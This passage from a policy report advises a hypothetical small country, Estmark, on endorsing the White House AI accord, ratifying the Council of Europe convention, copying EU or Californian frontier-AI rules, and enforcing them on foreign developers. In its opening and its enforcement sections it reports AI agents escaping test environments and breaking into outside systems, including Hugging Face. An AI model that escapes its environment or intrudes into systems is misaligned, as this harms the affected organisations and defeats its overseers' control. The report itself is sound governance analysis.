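On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company is to have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors that receives all the reports. The controls must also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects this clause to recently disclosed incidents in which models from Anthropic,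 OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass audits that tested different things.

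The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

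The auditors are thus due to start a month before the minimum standards exist. This order is defensible because an auditor can help a company write its standards, but it will make the first audits hard to compare. The standards for the audits are also unfinished. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies stressed the importance of developing such standards and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Because the wording about the boards is looser, a company could first convene its committee in March and still keep its commitment.

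Foreign governments have no right to see any of the results. The internal team and the auditor both report to the directors, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish a report or send it to any government, including the American one. A company could still choose to share its findings. Altman told Axios that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain "and elsewhere in the world" would become more important. This is encouraging, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

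Outsiders may learn more from a US government report due by about 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, but the law firm's list does not include foreign governments.

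The accord also covers fewer companies than a buyer might expect. Microsoft and Amazon have published safety frameworks but did not sign. All six signatories are American, so a state that endorsed the accord would get no assurance about models from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only one of the four texts that a state can ratify in the legal sense. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU and eleven states outside the Council, including the United States, took part in the negotiations. States without a frontier developer therefore helped to write it, and had more say in it than in the order or the accord.

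Signing the convention does not bind a state to its duties. When North Macedonia signed, Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reported that ratification would first require an analysis and changes to national law. The EU has signed, and the European Parliament backed its accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of the EU still had to give final approval, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* also lists the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel among the signatories.

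None of these steps brings the treaty into force, which takes five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, and then a wait of about three months. A government should check the ratification count kept by the Council's treaty office before treating the convention as binding law, because a treaty can have many signatories and still lack the ratifications it needs.

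The convention would do little about a foreign developer in any case. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its duties fall on states, covering public bodies and the companies that act for them. A state must also address the risks from other private companies, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to them or take other measures. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised this flexibility, which probably helped persuade so many governments to sign. It also means that the United States could ratify the convention and then argue that voluntary commitments like those in the accord were sufficient for its developers.

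Ratifying would oblige Estmark to protect its people from misuse of AI by its own authorities, for example in elections. That may be well worth doing, but it would not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

### Why a government might sign anyway

Ratifying is cheap and fast. Estmark could endorse the accord with a press release, whereas its own testing programme would need staff, computers and the developers' cooperation. In a related argument about rules in general, National Law Review says that developers know things about their systems that regulators do not, and that a detailed rulebook can soon be out of date. Both problems would be worse for Estmark than for the US government.

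Ratification also spares developers from conflicting duties. If Estmark and four other countries each copied the American 30-day review and ran their reviews one after another, a new model would wait 150 days, by which time its developer might well have a better one. Running the reviews at the same time would shorten the delay, but the developer would then have to satisfy five sets of security and secrecy rules for one unreleased model. Some developers would respond by leaving the smaller countries until last.

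Good relations with the US government are also valuable. The June order gives it a part in choosing who gets powerful models early, and Mondaq notes that the order sets no criteria for the choice. With that much discretion, US officials may treat a friendly government better than a difficult one. So far, though, there is no public evidence that an endorsement has helped anyone get early access.

### What an endorsement cannot secure

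An outside state that endorses the order or the accord cannot verify compliance and has no say in revisions. The US government and the companies could fix part of this with little trouble by publishing the test criteria or sending audit summaries to allied governments.

A conflict of interest would be harder to fix. The June order's stated purposes include "our global AI dominance". The order also lets the head of the NSA decide which models are dangerous enough to need special treatment, and the NSA also spies on foreign computer networks. A model that is very good at breaking into such networks is a threat to Estmark but might be useful to the NSA. The NSA may judge these cases fairly, but Estmark could not check, because the tests are classified.

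Defenders of ratification reply that voluntary practice can become law, and there is some evidence for this. A few companies began publishing capability thresholds in 2023, and more promised to at Seoul. California now requires large developers to describe how they set their thresholds, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. METR prints these passages beside the company policies they resemble. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

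The resemblance does not show that the Seoul promises caused the laws, since legislators could have borrowed the idea directly from the companies. Legislation, not endorsement, made the practice binding, and California and the EU each had leverage over the developers that Estmark lacks. The substance of the promises has also fared worse than their form. Publishing a framework is now a legal duty in California, while Anthropic's pledge to pause, the most burdensome promise in its policy, has disappeared. Defenders are probably right that endorsements help make a practice normal, but a state that wants a particular safeguard to last should not count on this.

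### Five questions for Estmark

Suppose the largest foreign developer in Estmark has signed the accord, and Estmark's government is considering a public endorsement. Its officials should ask five questions first:

1. Which version are we endorsing? Estmark can name a dated text and let its endorsement lapse if the authors change it. This costs nothing, and in the case of Anthropic's policy it would have put the February rewrite in front of Estmark's cabinet.
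2. Will any of our officials see a result? Estmark could ask the developer for its auditor's findings, or at least for confirmation that an audit took place. If the developer refuses, no ministry should cite the accord as evidence that a model is safe.
3. Who decides whether someone has broken the promise, and how would we hear about it? Under the accord, the board committee would probably know first, and Estmark might have to learn of it from the press.
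4. Does the text cover the suppliers and risks in our audit? If the cyber-defence tool runs on a signatory's model and the office assistant runs on a Chinese one, the accord is relevant only to the tool.
5. What do we give up by signing, and how could we get out? An endorsement with no conditions costs almost nothing. If the text also asked Estmark to drop a Chinese supplier or to refrain from passing rules of its own, the government should put a price on that before it signs.

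The accord does badly on the second and third questions. Estmark could still reasonably endorse it, provided the answer to the fifth is "nothing" and its hospitals and cyber-defence teams keep planning as if Estmark had not signed.

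## Adopting a foreign standard in domestic law

To adopt a foreign standard, a government needs a statute, a regulation or a purchasing rule. Its drafters must choose a template, and the two main ones are the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. They must also decide which models to cover, which company must comply, and whether to copy the foreign text, refer to it or accept proof of compliance with it. Finally, they need a plan for changes to the original.

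### The EU template

The EU AI Act of 2024 places light duties on all general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk". The light duties apply to models trained with at least 10^23 operations and consist of technical documentation and a copyright policy, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Berlin think tank interface explains that free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation rules unless they carry systemic risk.

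The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European AI Office, which supervises these models, can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure.

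The Act words these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a developer has to decide what level of systemic risk is acceptable and hold a model back until the model's risks are below that level. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists some ways to reduce these risks, such as filtering the training data or releasing the model in stages. The developer must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that companies must publish summaries of these reports and bring in independent evaluators. CSIS notes that a developer is exempt from the rule on evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find qualified experts.

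Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that does not sign is still bound by the Act but can show compliance in another way, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first to sign. The European Commission updates its list of signatories as it confirms signatures.

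The EU's Code of Practice is the most detailed part of its system, but it binds only the companies that chose it. A country that turned the Code into a statute would therefore be stricter than the EU itself, perhaps without intending to. The system is also new. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

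### The Californian template

SB 53 covers fewer models than the EU Act because of its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. It also covers a narrower set of harms, since its main duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

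Other American states have written similar legislation. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation, which California and New York considered and dropped. Massachusetts and Michigan have bills at earlier stages.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
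| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, plus any the AI Office designates | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million a year for the main duties |
| Safety framework | Required by the Code, with a published summary | Required and published |
| Outside evaluators | Required by the Code, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used them |
| Risks | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, threats to fundamental rights | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, loss of control |
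| Incidents | Include a single death or a serious cybersecurity breach | Mostly tied to catastrophic risk, or to injury after a loss of control or a theft of the model |
| Deadline for reporting | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

The two templates share the same basic procedure. CSIS found four measures in all nine texts it compared, which included six American state bills, the Code, the promises companies made in Seoul and a proposal by Anthropic. Under each, a developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses the model's risks and takes steps to reduce them. A country could write these four measures into law while requiring little that the large developers have not already accepted elsewhere.

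That is also why the four measures may achieve little. CSIS calls them the minimum that everyone involved could accept. It cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

The differences in scope matter more to a small country. Suppose criminals use a foreign model to shut down Estmark's hospitals for a week, killing two patients and causing $300 million in damage. If Estmark had copied the EU rules, the developer would have ten days to report a death its model had led to, but under a copy of SB 53 it would probably have nothing to report, because the losses are far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe and the model did what its users told it.

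### The compute threshold

Suppose the cyber-defence tool in Estmark's audit runs on a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is three times the EU threshold and 30 percent of California's. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would finish this training in about 35 days. The developer would have to give Estmark a risk assessment and incident reports if the country copied the EU threshold, but nothing if it copied California's, even though its cyber defence depends on the model. Even if fine-tuning counts towards the total, the developer would have to add another 7 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the original run, to reach California's threshold.

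The number of models covered depends heavily on the threshold. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are probably too low, since they include only models whose training compute outsiders could estimate. None of the three is an Anthropic model, although Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed the White House a month earlier. A regulator in Estmark would also lack compute figures for some models and would need a power to ask developers for them.

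Compute may also become a worse guide to what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what happens if progress stops coming mainly from larger initial training runs. Many more companies could then produce frontier models, and regulators could no longer rely on a general sense of which models matter. Michigan's bill addresses this with spending thresholds. It would cover a model that cost as little as $5 million in computing if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the drafters had in mind DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train. The EU's power to designate smaller models is simpler, but using that power requires knowing enough about the model.

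The revenue test also needs care. If the drafters copied California's $500 million threshold and a court counted only revenue earned in Estmark, the law would cover nobody, because the largest foreign developer earns $200 million a year there.

Most countries' rules describe the models they cover, or the kind of content those models produce, instead of setting numerical thresholds. South Korea is the main exception outside the EU. Descriptions don't go out of date as quickly, but they leave room for dispute about which models are covered, whereas a developer can check its model against a threshold.

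### Which company carries the duty

A duty on the developer can cover a model's training and testing, but a duty on the hospital or bank that uses the model is much easier to enforce. California's SB 53 imposes duties only on developers, while the EU also places light duties on companies that fine-tune someone else's model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have imposed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found that the more modest bills became law.

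One advantage of putting the duty on users is that a regulator often supervises them already. A central bank, for example, can write to the banks it licenses without waiting for parliament. But a duty added to an existing regulatory system usually keeps that system's triggers. Schwab and colleagues point out that if a model fails without causing a data breach, an outage or a suspicious payment, such a duty may never apply, however serious the failure.

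Estmark could split the legal duties between the developer and its customers. The developer would have to produce the safety documents, and public bodies, hospitals and banks could not buy a model without them. If the developer ignored the law, Estmark's own buyers would still be bound by it. This would also burden the buyers, since a hospital might have to give up a good product because of missing paperwork.

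### Copying, referring or recognising

The obvious method is to copy the foreign law's text, which gives local courts a complete law to work with. But the original may depend on institutions the copying country lacks. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the EU AI Act as product-safety law that relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are detailed technical rules written by European standards bodies. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply. According to Schwab and colleagues, no such standard yet exists for general-purpose AI models, so a country that copied the Act's provisions on these models would have the same gap in its own law.

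A law can instead refer to a foreign text, for example by requiring developers to follow the Code's chapter on safety and security. This is shorter and keeps the wording identical, which developers like. The drafters then have to say whether the law refers only to the text as of a particular date or also covers later amendments.

With recognition, a country keeps its own requirement but lets a developer meet it with evidence prepared for another regulator. Estmark would require a risk assessment and accept the EU Model Report as meeting that requirement. Because the report goes to the AI Office in Brussels, Estmark's law would have to require the developer to send Estmark a copy.

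Recognition is only as reliable as the evidence that a company complies. Many companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages AI, or say that they follow the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) warns that neither amounts to conformity with the EU Act. Estmark could still accept them as proof, but the EU does not treat them as sufficient.

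*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes adding a standard summary to each report to make it easier to reuse. The summary would give the version of the model, how much access the evaluators had, how they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, what statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the work met its own threshold without repeating it. Governments would need to agree on what a report must contain, which is much easier than agreeing on how safe a model must be. Without a common format, Christoph expects developers to have to prepare a different package for each country.

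Recognition could matter a lot for competition in a small market. Suppose a report written for Estmark costs a developer $2 million, while sending a copy of the EU report costs $50,000. The largest developer would spend 1 percent of its local revenue on the Estmark report. A smaller one earning $3 million a year in Estmark would spend two-thirds of that, and would probably leave. Estmark would then depend even more on the largest developer, which is the problem its audit was meant to help with.

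The disadvantage is that Estmark would get answers to questions that European officials asked. For instance, an EU report may not cover how the model behaves in Estmark's language. A short local supplement would fill this gap and cost much less than a full report.

### When the original changes

Both templates are still changing. In 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU and changed where some companies send their incident reports. A country that had copied the Act in 2025 would now have a power that the EU has abandoned and a reporting procedure that no longer matches the EU's.

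California's law, SB 53, is vulnerable in a different way, because the Trump administration wants a federal law that would override state rules on AI. A December 2025 order also set up a task force to challenge those rules in court. If either effort defeated SB 53, a copy of it in Estmark would remain in force, but developers would no longer have to write the documents for California that the copy relied on.

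Automatic updating solves the mismatch but creates a bigger problem, because Estmark's parliament would be bound by amendments it had never debated, including ones that weakened the law. Parliament could instead refer to a dated version of the foreign standard and require a minister to accept or reject each amendment within, say, 90 days, with the old version remaining in force until then. Ministry staff would have to read the amendments, and developers would sometimes face two versions at once, but this seems acceptable if it keeps the decision in Estmark.

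### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Schwab and colleagues have made the most detailed survey of how far outside states have got. They studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and coded individual provisions from the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, as they stood on 30 July 2026. The survey covers four areas:

- duties to assess systemic risk
- duties to test models or verify claims about them
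- prohibitions, and monitoring for breaches of them
- duties to report serious incidents

When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded a confirmed absence, so that a country without a rule would not be confused with one that nobody had checked. The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas (the paper's conclusion gives fifteen, after excluding subnational units). Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. The EU and Brazil have more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none. Eleven jurisdictions nominally cover all four areas, counting France and Germany, which get their coverage through EU law. Only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in every area. Even among these five, Japan has no binding provisions,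 and three of Brazil's four provisions on incident reporting are in a bill that has been pending for more than three years.

The gap between wording and legal force is clearest in testing. The researchers found 136 provisions on it, of which six are binding. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its section on testing lists Article 30 of South Korea's AI act as a binding provision that reaches the developer. The number outside the EU is therefore zero or one, depending on how one reads that article. Most of the instruments that require a test also don't specify what counts as passing.

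The survey is only a working paper, and it counts texts rather than measuring their effects. Because the researchers generally made one record for each section of a document, a long guideline can score higher than a short, strict law. They chose the countries deliberately, so the results may not hold elsewhere, and they left out defence and national security. They also built their four areas partly from the EU Act, which helps explain why the EU scores so well on them.

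Chile shows how copying can fail. Its government introduced an AI bill in 2024 with compulsory testing for both developers and users. One of two Chilean experts the researchers consulted said the government's later text was closely modelled on the EU AI Act. Universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not backed it. Meanwhile, a non-binding recommendation from Chile's consumer agency has led chatbots on commercial websites there to identify themselves as AI, according to another expert interview.

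Japan has gone further without a statute. Under its 2026 procurement guideline, suppliers must complete check sheets on testing, and officials verify a system before release and again after any major update to the model. Only companies that sell to the government have to comply. An interviewee told the researchers that Japanese companies read a ministry's guidance as an instruction to "obey". Another country cannot reproduce that attitude by copying the guideline.

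### The Brussels effect

A country might not need to adopt anything if EU rules reach it anyway. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. It is "de facto" when companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two, and "de jure" when other governments copy EU law. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, is the standard example. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with it and had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere.

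There is little evidence that the EU's AI Act has had a de jure Brussels Effect, in which other countries adopt similar rules in their own law. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed two laws that echo the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Schwab and colleagues found that some countries had adopted the Act's category of "high-risk" uses, but that none in their sample had adopted by name its separate category for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

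Similar rules in different places can have other causes. CSIS traces the compute threshold in most American state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order, and notes that many of the same experts and companies worked on the European and American texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the Code's working group on reducing technical risks. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) argues that the Act's influence abroad better fits the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments try out rules and revise them in light of one another's experience.

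Expectations of a de facto Brussels Effect have weakened. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought the effect particularly likely among large American companies with high-risk systems, but they were writing before the EU had settled its rules for frontier models. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media.

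The main dispute is whether a developer can comply for Europe alone. Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that it can, because the expensive part is building the model, and a developer can sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Under the GDPR, by contrast, companies had to change the systems themselves. Iradukunda (2025), whom they also summarise, argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the global baseline for companies that have signed it.

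Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than it seems, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules might require changes to the model itself if they are specific early enough. Whether a measure adopted for one market also affects others depends on the measure. A developer that filters dangerous material out of its training data would need a second training run to produce an unfiltered model for the rest of the world, so everyone gets the filtered one. Security also protects other countries, because thieves who cannot steal the model in one country cannot use it in another. But a developer can release a model in stages, block certain questions and answers, and provide documents in one market without doing so elsewhere. On this reasoning, Iradukunda is right about training and security, and Christoph is right about most of the rest.

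Researchers could test some of this by putting the same dangerous requests to a model from accounts inside and outside the EU and comparing the answers. Different answers would support Christoph. Identical answers would be consistent with Iradukunda's view but would not prove it, because the developer might have behaved the same way without the Code. To show that the Code made the difference, researchers would need to find a safeguard that signatories added worldwide after August 2025 and that Meta did not add. Internal records showing why a developer changed its training would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

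Switzerland already relies on this effect. The survey includes only one Swiss document, and the expert who reviewed the findings attributed this to the reach of the EU Act. If the reasoning above is right, the Swiss benefit from safer training and better security. However, they have no right to see the reports, and no Swiss official can act on them.

### What Estmark gains and loses

Estmark's regulator would need staff to review what developers send. If each model took 30 working days to review, the roughly eighteen models above 10^25 would take 540 working days, or a year's work for about two and a half full-time officials. The three above 10^26 would take 90. Neither workload is a serious burden for a government that spends $500 million a year on AI, so workload is a poor reason to choose the higher threshold.

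| Choice | What Estmark gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the EU duties at 10^25 | Covers the model behind its cyber-defence tool, and smaller incidents | Needs standards that do not exist yet, and may drive out smaller developers |
| Copy SB 53 at 10^26 | A short law, and duties that the largest developers already meet | Misses that model, and probably the hospital attack |
| Recognise EU reports at 10^25 | The same models as the first choice, at little cost to developers | Depends on the EU's questions and on the EU keeping its rules |
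| Bind local users only | A law wholly within Estmark's own reach | Learns only what the seller chooses to tell the buyer |
| Pass no law and rely on the EU | Safer training and better security, at no cost | Sees no reports and cannot act on a failure |

Recognition looks like the best starting point. The documents are the part of the EU system least likely to reach Estmark without action by Estmark. They are also the easiest to request, because the developer has already written them for Brussels. Estmark could add the EU's lower threshold for reporting incidents and a supplement on its own language, and forbid public bodies from buying a covered model without the report.

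This approach is weakest when a developer does not sell in the EU or delays its European release. The developer would then have no report to copy, so Estmark would have to choose between accepting the developer's Californian framework, paying for its own tests and doing without the model. The law should settle that choice in advance, since the first such model may be one that the cyber-defence team badly wants.

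## Enforcing rules on a developer based abroad

Estmark's police cannot search an office in San Francisco, and courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. To enforce a safety law on a developer based abroad, the government therefore has to tie compliance to something within its reach that the developer wants to keep, usually the developer's customers in Estmark.

### How a law reaches a foreign company, and how a company slips out

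A government first needs rules that apply to any developer serving its market, wherever the developer is based. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, so being based in the US doesn't exempt a developer, as a lawyer explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer can avoid such rules by blocking local accounts or releasing a model late. It can also keep the model for internal use and say that the model was never placed on any market. Some local customers will still reach a blocked model through a foreign reseller, and the developer may then earn money from a country whose rules it claims don't apply to it.

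The regulator also needs a local contact. Article 54 of the Act (2024 text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before selling a model there. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This warning is useful, but the resignation leaves the regulator without a local contact just as the dispute begins. A developer could also refuse to appoint anyone, or pick a small firm that knows only what the developer sends it.

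A regulator can then demand information, but a company can answer narrowly, and an outsider may not notice what is missing. The EU has two ways of checking. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a power to evaluate a model directly, with help from independent experts and with access to its source code if necessary. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

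The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the provision, allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The limit is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The same ceiling applies to a company that withholds information or access to a model (Christoph gives a ceiling of 1 percent for these cases, which the official text does not contain). The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer with good lawyers can prolong this process for years, and one with no assets in the country might not pay.

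A regulator's last resort is to remove a model from the market. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Alternatively, the developer can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding. A developer can't easily evade a removal order, although copies of an open-weight model will stay in circulation. The developer's main protection is that the order also hurts the regulator's own citizens. If Estmark removed the model behind both systems in its audit, it would cause the outage it had been worrying about, at a cost of $9.5 million by the time both replacements were running.

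### The EU's first four months

The AI Office received its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used them within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. At the start of September the Commission would not name the recipients or say where they were based, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

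In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that Brussels had asked for information about attacks by their models. During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had already sent documents voluntarily. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), summarising Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office found these insufficient. Both companies faced these questions even though they had signed the Code of Practice. Christoph had noted earlier that the Commission promised signatories more trust and warned other companies to expect more questions.

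The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

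Both companies were testing when the attacks happened, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the Act. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules to the test itself, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as he thinks happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the escape instead as a failure to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that arise from development as well as use.

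The official's reading is the more natural one for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, but it is harder to defend for a model that was not on sale anywhere. If the lawyers win on that point, a developer could keep its most dangerous work outside EU law by not selling the result yet, and a state outside the EU that copied the Act would have the same gap in its own law. Estmark could avoid this gap by requiring any developer that sells there to report when one of its models, released or not, breaks into a system in Estmark.

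Even a clear legal victory may take a long time. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, and took about 32 months to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements, in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Meta can still reply before any decision. A frontier developer would replace its model several times in such a period. The AI Office is also short of staff. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, while a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Early enforcement will also be patchy because older models have a later deadline.

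### American pressure

The US government can retaliate against governments that enforce their rules on American developers. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations aimed at American technology companies. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's technology law. After the EU fined Google in July 2026, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, as Stan reports. Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to these tensions.

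The EU has continued enforcement so far. It sent its AI requests for information a month after the tariff threat and announced its preliminary findings against Meta in December. But these steps do little harm to an American company, so it's not yet clear whether the Commission would persist with measures that would hurt one seriously.

Canada gave way much sooner. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments fell due. South Korea made a softer concession that November, when it promised in a joint statement with the US that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. Neither dispute was about AI safety, but they suggest how little room a country has to resist when most of its exports go to the state whose companies it wants to regulate, as Canada's do.

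Pressure may also be less effective when the developer has clearly done harm. A president can more easily defend an American company against a European paperwork rule than one whose agents broke into other people's computers, including some in the United States.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is the main law of this kind outside the EU. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. It applies only to models that meet the decree's threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, use the most advanced techniques, and could have serious, widespread effects on people's lives, safety or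 rights. When the law took effect, officials said that no model yet met all these conditions.

A foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of the size tests in the decree. These include worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) and an average of a million Korean users a day. If the representative breaks the law while doing this job, the Act treats the company as having broken it.

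The fines are tiny by comparison, with a maximum of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover takes in that much about every half minute. A company can be fined for failing to appoint a representative, failing to tell users about certain uses of AI, or disobeying an order from the ministry to stop or correct a violation. A breach of the safety duty therefore carries no fine unless the company also disobeys such an order. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines, so by December 2026 it had not punished anyone under the law.

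Korea may get cooperation anyway, because its market is large and enthusiastic about AI, and a developer that hopes to sell to Korean ministries and conglomerates will probably not want a public order against it. In that case the law works mainly by formally stating a duty and naming someone who has to answer for it. It would have little effect on a developer that had already decided the Korean market was not worth the trouble of complying.

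### The Medicare portal

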